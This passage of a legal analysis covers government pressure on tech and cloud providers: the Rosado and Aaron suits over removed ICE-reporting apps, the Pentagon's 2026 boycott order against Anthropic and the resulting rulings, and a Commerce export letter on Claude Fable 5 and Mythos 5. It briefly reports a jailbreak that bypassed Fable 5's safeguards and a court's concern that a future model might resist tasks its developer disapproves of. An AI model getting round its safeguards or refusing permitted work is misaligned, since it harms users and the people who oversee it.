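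The developer would still have to show that the provider did not act for its own reasons. Posner asked why the card companies had not acted years earlier, and the developer could ask the same about the provider. If the provider had hosted the same model for a year under the same policy without complaint, its sudden claim of a violation would be hard to believe. Amazon's weeks of warnings would have hurt Parler on this point. WikiLeaks apparently received no warnings, but it would have found coercion harder to prove than causation, because the senator's staff who contacted Amazon seem mainly to have asked questions.

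A letter can also give a provider a new reason to act, apart from any threat. Posner accepted that Tharp would have had a point if the card companies had not already known what Backpage advertised. If the department's letter contained logs showing that the developer's model was breaking into hospital computers, the provider might have acted on the logs and ignored any threat. The developer would have a stronger case if the letter repeated facts the provider already knew and mentioned the provider's government contracts as a reminder.

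The customer's size also affects the inference. Visa and Mastercard lost almost nothing by dropping Backpage, but a cloud supplier that dropped Anthropic would lose a very large customer. It would need a very good reason to do so, and a court might readily believe the reason was a threat. A small developer is easier to drop and may have more trouble proving why it was dropped, because the provider can say the account was never worth keeping.

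If the department had written to three providers and only one had acted, the government would argue that the inaction of the other two proved the letter was harmless. I think Alito is right that one company's refusal does not show that another felt free to refuse. The providers may have different government contracts or different pending investigations.

A single letter makes it easy to trace the past cutoff to the department, but it also makes an injunction harder to get. Dart's office was still pursuing Backpage when the Seventh Circuit ruled, whereas a department that wrote once and sent nothing more could argue, as the government did successfully in *Murthy*, that the pressure had ended and the provider was free to take the developer back. The developer would therefore want to sue while the letter still stood and ask for an order requiring the department to withdraw it in writing to the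 provider.

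## Apps and groups reporting immigration enforcement, 2025–2026

In October 2025, Apple removed several apps and Facebook removed a group that people used to report on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Justice Department had contacted both companies, and Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that it had done so. Two of the people affected, Kae Rosado and Mark Hodges, won an injunction in April 2026, despite the rules on standing that had defeated the *Murthy* plaintiffs. Their case did not involve a cloud host, but a cloud customer might be cut off in the same way, where an official contacts the company and the company suddenly removes the customer, citing its own rules.

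### The removals

ICEBlock, an iPhone app developed by Joshua Aaron, let users report where they had seen ICE agents. It entered Apple's App Store in April 2025, and CNN ran a feature on it on 30 June. Officials responded almost at once, according to the *Verified Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2026) that Rosado and Hodges's company later filed. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said her department was working with the Justice Department to see if they could prosecute CNN for its report. Bondi told Fox News that she was looking at Aaron and that he had "better watch out".

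On 2 October Apple removed ICEBlock and a similar app, Red Dot. Bondi told Fox that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. The next day Apple removed Eyes Up, an app from Hodges's company, Kreisau Group, that stores and displays videos of ICE operations.

Rosado's Facebook group, "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", had nearly 100,000 members by then. On 12 October Laura Loomer, a political activist, tagged Bondi and Noem in a post about the group and suggested the Justice Department contact Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, Meta. Facebook disabled the group within two days. On 14 October Bondi wrote that Facebook had acted "following outreach from" her department, which would "continue engaging tech companies". Noem also credited the department, wrote that platforms must be "PROACTIVE" against doxxing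 (publishing identifying details), and promised to prosecute people who doxxed agents.

### Standing in the Rosado case

Rosado and Hodges sued Bondi and Noem in federal court in Chicago on 11 February 2026. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, represented them. Like the *Murthy* plaintiffs, Rosado and Hodges asked for a preliminary injunction, so they needed evidence and not only plausible allegations.

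Injury was the easiest element to establish. Rosado lost her group and everything its members had posted there, and Hodges could no longer distribute his app, Eyes Up, on iPhones. Rosado started a second group, which grew to about 50,000 members, and Eyes Up stayed on its own website and on Google Play. But both had lost a way of reaching people, and the loss was continuing.

Most of the *Murthy* plaintiffs failed because they could not trace the platforms' restrictions on their content to the government. Rosado had most of the evidence needed to show that link, because Bondi identified the department, the platform and the group in her post of 14 October and said the department had contacted the platform before the removal.

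Hodges had weaker evidence linking his app's removal to the government, because Bondi had named ICEBlock and not Eyes Up. But Apple said publicly that it had removed ICEBlock and "similar apps" because of information from law enforcement, and it gave Hodges and Aaron the same reason in their removal notices. These explanations and the one-day gap between the removals make it likely that a single government contact led to both.

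The companies may still have acted for their own reasons, and the government argued in March that Rosado and Hodges could not rule this out, according to MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles Creators Of ICE Reporting Tools*. Rosado and Hodges' best counterevidence was how the companies had treated the same content before October.

Facebook had removed only five items from Rosado's group, out of thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments. It had told her these were "participant violations" that "don't hurt your group". It then disabled the group for breaking its standards "multiple times", although its published policy is to remove a group when the group's own moderators repeatedly post or approve prohibited content. Rosado says the group's moderators neither posted nor approved the five items.

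Apple reviewed Eyes Up in August 2025, raised some unrelated problems and approved it once Hodges had fixed them. Five weeks later it decided that the app violated guideline 1.1.1, which prohibits "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". The guideline was an odd fit for an archive of videos, and Apple had rarely used it against US developers, removing three of their apps under it in 2022, four in 2023 and none in 2024.

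In *Murthy*, by contrast, Facebook had started restricting Jill Hines's pages before the White House got involved. Facebook's tolerance of Rosado's second group also suggests that the company did not object to the subject itself. However, Rosado ran the second group under stricter rules, which weakens this evidence. Moderators vetted each new member and allowed only posts about sightings in Chicago.

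An injunction also requires a risk of future harm that the court can reduce. In June the government argued that Rosado and Hodges had not alleged any official contact with Apple or Meta about their speech since the previous year, according to MediaPost's *Trump Admin To Judge*. A similar argument had worked in *Murthy*. But Rosado's group was still disabled, Apple had rejected an appeal to reinstate Eyes Up, and Rosado and Hodges said Bondi and Noem had never withdrawn their demands or threats. Bondi had also promised more contact with technology companies, whereas the pressure in *Murthy* had subsided.

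Judge Jorge Alonso granted the injunction on 17 April. On 4 August he denied the government's motion to dismiss for lack of jurisdiction and failure to state a claim. Redress remained the least certain element, because Apple would be free to take Eyes Up back once the threat was removed but might still prefer not to.

### How the court found coercion

Alonso concluded that Bondi and Noem had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and suggesting that the companies could be prosecuted if they refused, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. He accepted that the officials' statements might not be direct threats to prosecute Facebook and Apple. But he called them "intimations of a threat" and wrote of "thinly veiled threats", according to a Chicago Tribune report in the Miami Herald.

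The facts fit the factors from *Vullo* well. Bondi ran the department that prosecutes federal crimes, she described her own message as a demand, and Apple removed ICEBlock the same day. Noem's remark about CNN probably mattered too, because if a news channel could face charges for describing an app, the company distributing it had more reason to fear them.

The government replied that the statements about ICEBlock were not directed at Apple or Meta and did not concern Eyes Up or Rosado's group. This is its strongest point on coercion, since no official had publicly threatened to prosecute either company by name. It also said that Bondi's and Noem's posts of 14 October could not be threats because Facebook had already removed the group. The posts could not have caused the removal, but they could be evidence that the department had asked for it, and they gave Facebook a reason not to reverse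 it.

### The government's safety argument

The government argued that Bondi "simply requested" the removals because the content put officers at risk, and that the facts Rosado and Hodges alleged were "equally consistent" with this account. If the department showed Apple evidence that people were using an app to find and attack agents, Apple could have removed it without being coerced.

Alonso had already found in April that the officials had probably gone further than a request, and in August he rejected the motion containing this argument. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Bondi's own statement that she was "demanding" ICEBlock's removal.

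The safety argument is weakest for Eyes Up. Hodges or other moderators watch every video before publishing it, so agents would normally have left by the time it appeared. Hodges explained this to Apple in his appeal and offered to address any safety concerns. Rosado's group is a harder case because its members posted current locations. Rosado said it was meant to help people avoid ICE operations, but an attacker could use the same posts. The department could have given Facebook evidence of specific dangerous posts without demanding that it remove the whole group.

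### The injunction and the settlement

The two sides could not agree on the wording of the injunction, so Alonso based it on the Seventh Circuit's order in *Backpage v. Dart*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated 5 May, bars the officials and their staff from taking any action, "formal or informal", to demand that Facebook suppress the group or Apple suppress Eyes Up, or to pressure either company to do so. It also bars them from threatening either company with sanctions for restoring the content.

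Alonso's order went further than the one against Sheriff Dart, which covered coercion and threats. Officials could violate it by making a demand, even without a threat. The government's lawyers also had seven days to send the order to Apple and Meta, including everyone there whom officials had contacted about the removals. This gave those people written notice that officials could no longer pressure them. The companies were not defendants, and Alonso did not order them to restore anything.

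FIRE's *VICTORY* announced on 13 November that the government had agreed the day before to end the pressure permanently. The court then converted the preliminary injunction into a permanent one. By then Bondi and Noem had left office, but Rosado and Hodges had sued them in their official capacities, so their successors had replaced them as defendants.

The settlement protects only one Facebook group and one app. It does not stop officials from contacting companies about other apps and groups, although *Vullo* still forbids them to coerce anyone. The parties settled eight days before the deadline for gathering evidence. Alonso had approved a confidentiality order in August, so the public may never see what the department's staff wrote to Apple and Facebook.

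### The ICEBlock suit

Aaron sued separately in Washington, DC, on 8 December 2025. His app had more than 1.14 million users when Apple removed it, according to AEI's *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*. Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025) reports that he sued Bondi, Noem, two other senior immigration officials and ten unidentified officials, but not Apple.

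Aaron claims that officials coerced Apple and that they retaliated against him by threatening to investigate and prosecute him. He says the threats led him to drop plans for an Android version, change his travel and switch to encrypted communications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

Aaron's *Amended Complaint* (2026) opens with Bondi's statement about "demanding" the removal and treats it as an admission. In the *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the government counters that Aaron's allegations about the content of the private communications are speculative and conclusory, and that he has not shown the kind of threat that the NRA described in *Vullo*.

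The *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) adds that the "obvious alternative explanation" is that Apple received new evidence of safety risks and reconsidered the app. It points out that Apple had hesitated before approving ICEBlock. That hesitation gives the government a better argument about Apple's own motives than it had for Eyes Up, although Apple then kept ICEBlock in the store for about six months.

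The government also argues that Aaron has identified no concrete step towards investigating or prosecuting him in the nearly seven months since the officials' statements. This argument helps the government against the retaliation claim because it makes either step look unlikely, but it fits poorly with the officials' public claims that the app was illegal.

Judge Dabney Friedrich had not ruled on the motion to dismiss by 16 November 2026, according to the Clearinghouse's copy of the docket. Aaron's lawyers have sent her three notices of new legal authority, the first of them three days after Alonso's April ruling. She does not have to follow that ruling because Alonso's court is in a different circuit.

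### If the officials had kept quiet

Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) argues that Bondi and other officials gave Rosado and Hodges most of the evidence for their case and then publicised it. That is roughly right, at least for Rosado. Without the officials' posts, she would have had only Facebook's notice about its standards, its earlier assurances and its suspicious change of mind. Facebook would not have supplied the missing evidence. When a reporter asked whether the Justice Department had requested the removal, Facebook's spokesperson declined to comment and pointed to Bondi's post. Loomer had also written that a source in the department told her about its contact with Facebook, but an activist's account of an anonymous source is poor evidence.

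Hodges would have been somewhat better off, because Apple told him that law enforcement had provided information about his app. But he still would not have known who had contacted Apple or whether they had demanded anything.

Officials can also exaggerate when they claim credit. On 8 October Bondi said that "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps", but ICEBlock was an iPhone app and Aaron had dropped his plans for an Android version. She may have meant similar apps. Such a claim is more convincing when the company's behaviour matches it, as Facebook's and Apple's did.

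Even an accurate boast reveals little about what an official said in private. AEI expects the ICEBlock case to depend on those private statements, which Aaron has been unable to get. His lawyers say the Attorney General refused to disclose the 2 October communications in response to a freedom-of-information request and requests from Congress, and they ask the court to infer that the messages were coercive. The government answers that the records may be exempt from disclosure or the department may not have processed them yet. It also opposes letting Aaron gather evidence on standing before the judge rules on its motion.

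A plaintiff usually gets access to such messages only after surviving a motion to dismiss, which requires some facts about the pressure. Bondi's public statements helped Rosado and Hodges get past that stage. But if a cloud host ended an AI developer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and no official claimed credit, the developer might not know there was anyone in government to sue.

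## The Pentagon's 2026 order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used a social media post to tell every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's Claude models and also sell computing to the military, so the order, read literally, applied to them. A federal judge in California ruled it unlawful six months later. There is no public evidence that any of the three stopped serving Anthropic in the meantime.

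### The dispute over use limits

The military began using Claude in 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits at first caused little concern at the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

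That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. He also made his case publicly in a January essay and a February interview with the New York Times.

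On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

In a Truth Social post about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth's post on X followed a little over an hour later.

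### Why the order covered cloud providers

Hegseth wrote that, "effective immediately", no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". An official demand that third parties stop dealing with a target is a secondary boycott. He also directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and said his decision was final.

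He made no exception for civilian work. Renting out servers is commercial activity, and so is selling customers access to Claude. Taken literally, the post required cloud providers with defence contracts to stop Anthropic's training runs and take down the Anthropic models they served to the public, or risk losing those contracts.

Complying with the order literally would also have hurt the department. The military got Claude through partners' platforms, and Hegseth said in the same post that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. If the partners had cut all ties at once, the department could have lost Claude that evening. A cloud provider's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that Hegseth did not mean the order literally.

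Still, a provider that wanted to obey might have been able to justify doing so under its contract. If Anthropic's own contract has a clause like AWS's standard one on government requests, it would easily cover a written order from the defence secretary.

The department's formal paperwork, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from the department's systems and from contractors' work on those systems. The paperwork omitted the ban on all commercial activity, but the department did not withdraw it.

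### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

In early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said publicly that Claude would remain available to their customers for work unrelated to the department. The department had made the same distinction between defence work and other work in its formal letters, but Hegseth had not in his post. Microsoft also filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic's request for emergency relief.

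Those statements mostly concerned the cloud providers' sale of Claude. The evidence suggests that they also kept renting Anthropic the machines it trains on. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described the harm to Anthropic in some detail and mentioned no cloud provider that had suspended it. Anthropic's later share prospectus still listed all three providers among its main suppliers.

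The cloud providers had good reasons to resist. Anthropic was a huge customer, and the post was so broad that its legality looked doubtful from the start. The narrower letters also arrived within days, so the companies could satisfy the department without losing Anthropic. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a quieter, more plausible request, or to one about a smaller developer.

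TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations also supported Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### Effects on customers and contractors

Other companies were more nervous than the cloud providers. Anthropic said that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms sent alerts suggesting that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

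Defence contractors that had built Claude into their products began assessing whether they could do without it, and many sought to stop relying on it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trump's directive to civilian agencies may explain that switch better than Hegseth's post does.

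Federal agencies moved fastest. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI platform the same day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It produced these figures for a lawsuit, so they may be on the high side. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because by then she had blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction, issued on 26 March, 27 days after the posts. (EFF dates the injunction to 24 March, but Lin's own judgment gives the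 26th.)

### Why a social media post was final agency action

Lin decided the case on 27 August by summary judgment, ruling without a trial because the facts that mattered were not in dispute. Anthropic had challenged Hegseth's order partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. Courts generally review only final agency action under that law. The Supreme Court explained in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences.

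The government argued that the ban on commercial activity was not final, because Hegseth had no power to issue such a broad order and so could not have meant it. Lin thought this reasoning would defeat the purpose of judicial review, because courts could then never strike down the orders that most exceeded an official's powers.

She took a practical approach to both conditions. Hegseth ran the department, so nobody above him there had to approve the decision, and he had stated it without qualification. The order also had consequences, because any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the military was violating it from the moment he posted it. The department has wide discretion over whom it hires and could have enforced the ban by quietly not renewing a violator's contracts.

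The part about legal consequences is more debatable, because a contractor that ignored an order with no legal basis would arguably have broken no law. But the government weakened this argument at the preliminary injunction hearing, when its lawyer refused to agree to a court order against the ban and said that the department "will take action as needed". A contractor could hardly treat the ban as meaningless while the government might still enforce it.

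Once Lin had found the ban final, the rest of the decision was easy because the government conceded that no statute authorised the ban and did not try to defend it. The law that Hegseth had invoked, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, but not tell other companies whom they may do business with. Lin left open whether Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic, in the same post, was also final on its own, calling it a "close call".

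This reasoning depends heavily on how Hegseth phrased the order. If he had written only that he hoped companies would reconsider dealing with Anthropic, Anthropic would have struggled to show that he had made a decision. An official who pressures a cloud provider gently or in private is therefore harder to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. A First Amendment claim avoids this problem because it does not require final agency action.

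### The retaliation claim

Under the test for First Amendment retaliation that Lin applied, a plaintiff must first prove three things:

- it engaged in activity that the First Amendment protects
- the official's actions would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing
- the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor for the official

The government can then still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway, and not merely that it *could* have.

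The government did not dispute the second element. On the first, it argued that the case was about a contract, not speech. Lin responded by citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about insurance. Amodei's public remarks about autonomous weapons and surveillance were speech on a matter of public concern, even though they were also about a contract his company was negotiating.

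Lin needed nothing more from *Vullo*. She treated Hegseth's order as a punishment in itself, so she did not have to ask whether he had coerced Amazon or Google. Anthropic also avoided the traceability problem in *Murthy* and could win even though no cloud provider had obeyed the order.

EFF and other groups had made the more ambitious argument that building a language model involves expressive choices, so making Anthropic remove its guardrails would compel it to speak differently. Lin ruled on retaliation and did not decide the claims about content and viewpoint, so the judgment does not settle how far the First Amendment protects a model.

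Lin relied largely on what the officials had written to determine their motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The department's internal justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

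The government's best answer was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that the penalties came only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Hegseth had threatened the penalties on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said Anthropic could avoid them by agreeing. This suggests the refusal mattered a great deal.

Lin replied that Anthropic had worked under the same limits for two years while the department praised it, and that nobody there had called it a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She added that the government had told the court Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, which implied that signing would not have removed the risk. This last point is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, but the breadth of the punishment supports her conclusion. If the department had only wanted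 a supplier with fewer conditions, it could have switched suppliers without stopping a cloud company from renting servers to Anthropic for civilian work.

The government also asked the court to apply the more lenient test used when the government acts as an employer or a customer. That test balances the government's interests against the speaker's. Lin held that it did not apply, because ordering private companies to take part in a boycott is a use of governmental power, not a purchasing decision. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test anyway.

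### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it deprives anyone of liberty or property. Damage to a reputation can trigger this requirement only if the government also takes away a legal right or status, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". The Supreme Court applied the rule in 1971 to a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and ban alcohol sales to them. Lin found that Hegseth had treated Anthropic comparably by labelling it a danger to national security and taking away its right to compete for government work.

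Anthropic had known that the department disliked its contract terms, but it had no chance to answer the security allegations before the penalties took effect. Michael made a basic mistake in his memo when he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government no longer disputes this. A single exchange of letters before the penalties might have corrected the mistake.

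The government cannot always give notice before it imposes a penalty. It can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before explaining why, because the group would move the money if warned. Lin saw no such urgency here, particularly as Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

She set aside the section 3252 designation for other reasons too. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, as the statute requires.

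Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only provisional steps. But she refused the government's request to delay the permanent injunction by a week.

### The government's case

Lin acknowledged that the department is free to choose its suppliers. Her injunction does not require it to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending a contract. Hegseth had told Amodei that other available suppliers had never asked for such limits, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them.

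The concerns about trust also deserve more credit than the language of the posts suggests. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. A commander might well not want to phone a supplier during an operation, even if Anthropic could call this flexibility. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

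Lawfare, a legal publication otherwise critical of Hegseth's actions, accepted that Claude raised real questions about vendor reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is sympathetic to the administration, but the argument does not depend on that.

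Courts also usually defer to the government on national security, because judges know less about it and mistakes can do great harm. Lin accepted this in principle, but found that officials had not acted as though they believed their own warnings. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national defence three days before he called it a risk. By April the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model for cybersecurity work.

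These concerns are reasons to keep Claude out of military systems. They do much less to justify the boycott, since the department gains no security if Amazon stops hosting a chatbot for civilians. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the department could exclude Claude from its own supply chain.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a second time, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that Act has 60 days to take its case to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to litigate in two courts, and filed both cases on 9 March.

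The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the beginning, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Katsas read the 2018 Act to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The person need not be an adversary or have a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions did not help its case.

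Katsas also answered the point that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, he argued, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Lin had considered the same risk and thought the department could manage it, since it tests every new model and decides when to deploy it. Her argument is strong for crude sabotage but weaker if the worry is that a future Claude will be reluctant to do things Anthropic disapproves of, because testers may not think to try every such task.

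The majority held that any error in the notice given to Anthropic was harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response, and on 3 June refused to reverse its decision.

The two courts disagree most directly about motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI. Lin had attributed the punishment to Anthropic's public criticism of the department during the negotiations. Both explanations could be partly true, but the contract explanation is more convincing for a designation limited to the department's supply chain than for a ban on all commercial activity.

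Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the Act covers only subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". Openly enforcing a contract is neither subversive nor deceptive. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being branded a security threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups that had backed Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

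### What remains in force

The D.C. Circuit did not revive the boycott. Anthropic had challenged only the 2018 Act designation in that court, and Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had itself told the D.C. Circuit in September that the two designations were distinct actions under different statutes.

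| Measure | Whom or what it covers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive to federal agencies | All federal use of Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin for the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Every company that does business with the military | Set aside by Lin; the government concedes that no statute supports it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Sensitive national security systems | Set aside by Lin |
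| Designation under the 2018 Act | Claude in the department's systems and in contractors' defence work | In force |

Appeals could still change this. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

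For now, a cloud provider may rent computers to Anthropic and sell Claude to civilian customers, but may not use Claude in its work for the department. Some contractors may find this too complicated. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A small contractor might well do so, since keeping Claude out of one part of its business could cost more than replacing it everywhere. Hegseth had no power to order a full boycott, but such decisions would produce part of one.

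## The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, unlike Hegseth, used a power that Congress had granted. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it did not. Later that day the department sent Anthropic a letter about the models under export-control law, and within five hours the company had switched off both for every customer in the world.

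### The request and the refusal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

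Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report. At least five other companies had also called by Friday morning.

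The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico, reports that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and other senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic. But an Anthropic source told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a national security threat. The source said the government called at 1 pm on Friday, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, and did not explain the threat.

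David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's representatives told officials that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could produce the same results.

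Whichever account of the morning is right, both models were still running when the demand's 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 pm and when Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine when a company needs a licence to send something abroad. BIS usually sets controls through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company privately and with immediate effect.

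Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department often follows them with public rules. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign national in the world instead of a few suspect customers.

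The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including many of Anthropic's employees, through a rule on deemed exports. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the release as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Formally, Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could apply for licences through a BIS website, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter. But the requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not obtain licences for millions of foreign users that evening.

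Americans lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a Canadian in California would still have had access. Business accounts posed a similar problem, because a US bank may employ hundreds of foreign nationals. Lutnick had warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so guessing would have been a serious risk for Anthropic.

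Anthropic therefore cut off more service than the letter required, as Microsoft apparently did with Nayara. But Anthropic could not tell which of its users the letter covered, while Microsoft knew which customer the EU had sanctioned. With more time, Anthropic might have kept serving a few organisations that could vouch for their staff.

### What happened on the cloud platforms

Anthropic also sold Fable through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. AWS, which resells Claude models through its Bedrock service, said late on Friday that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

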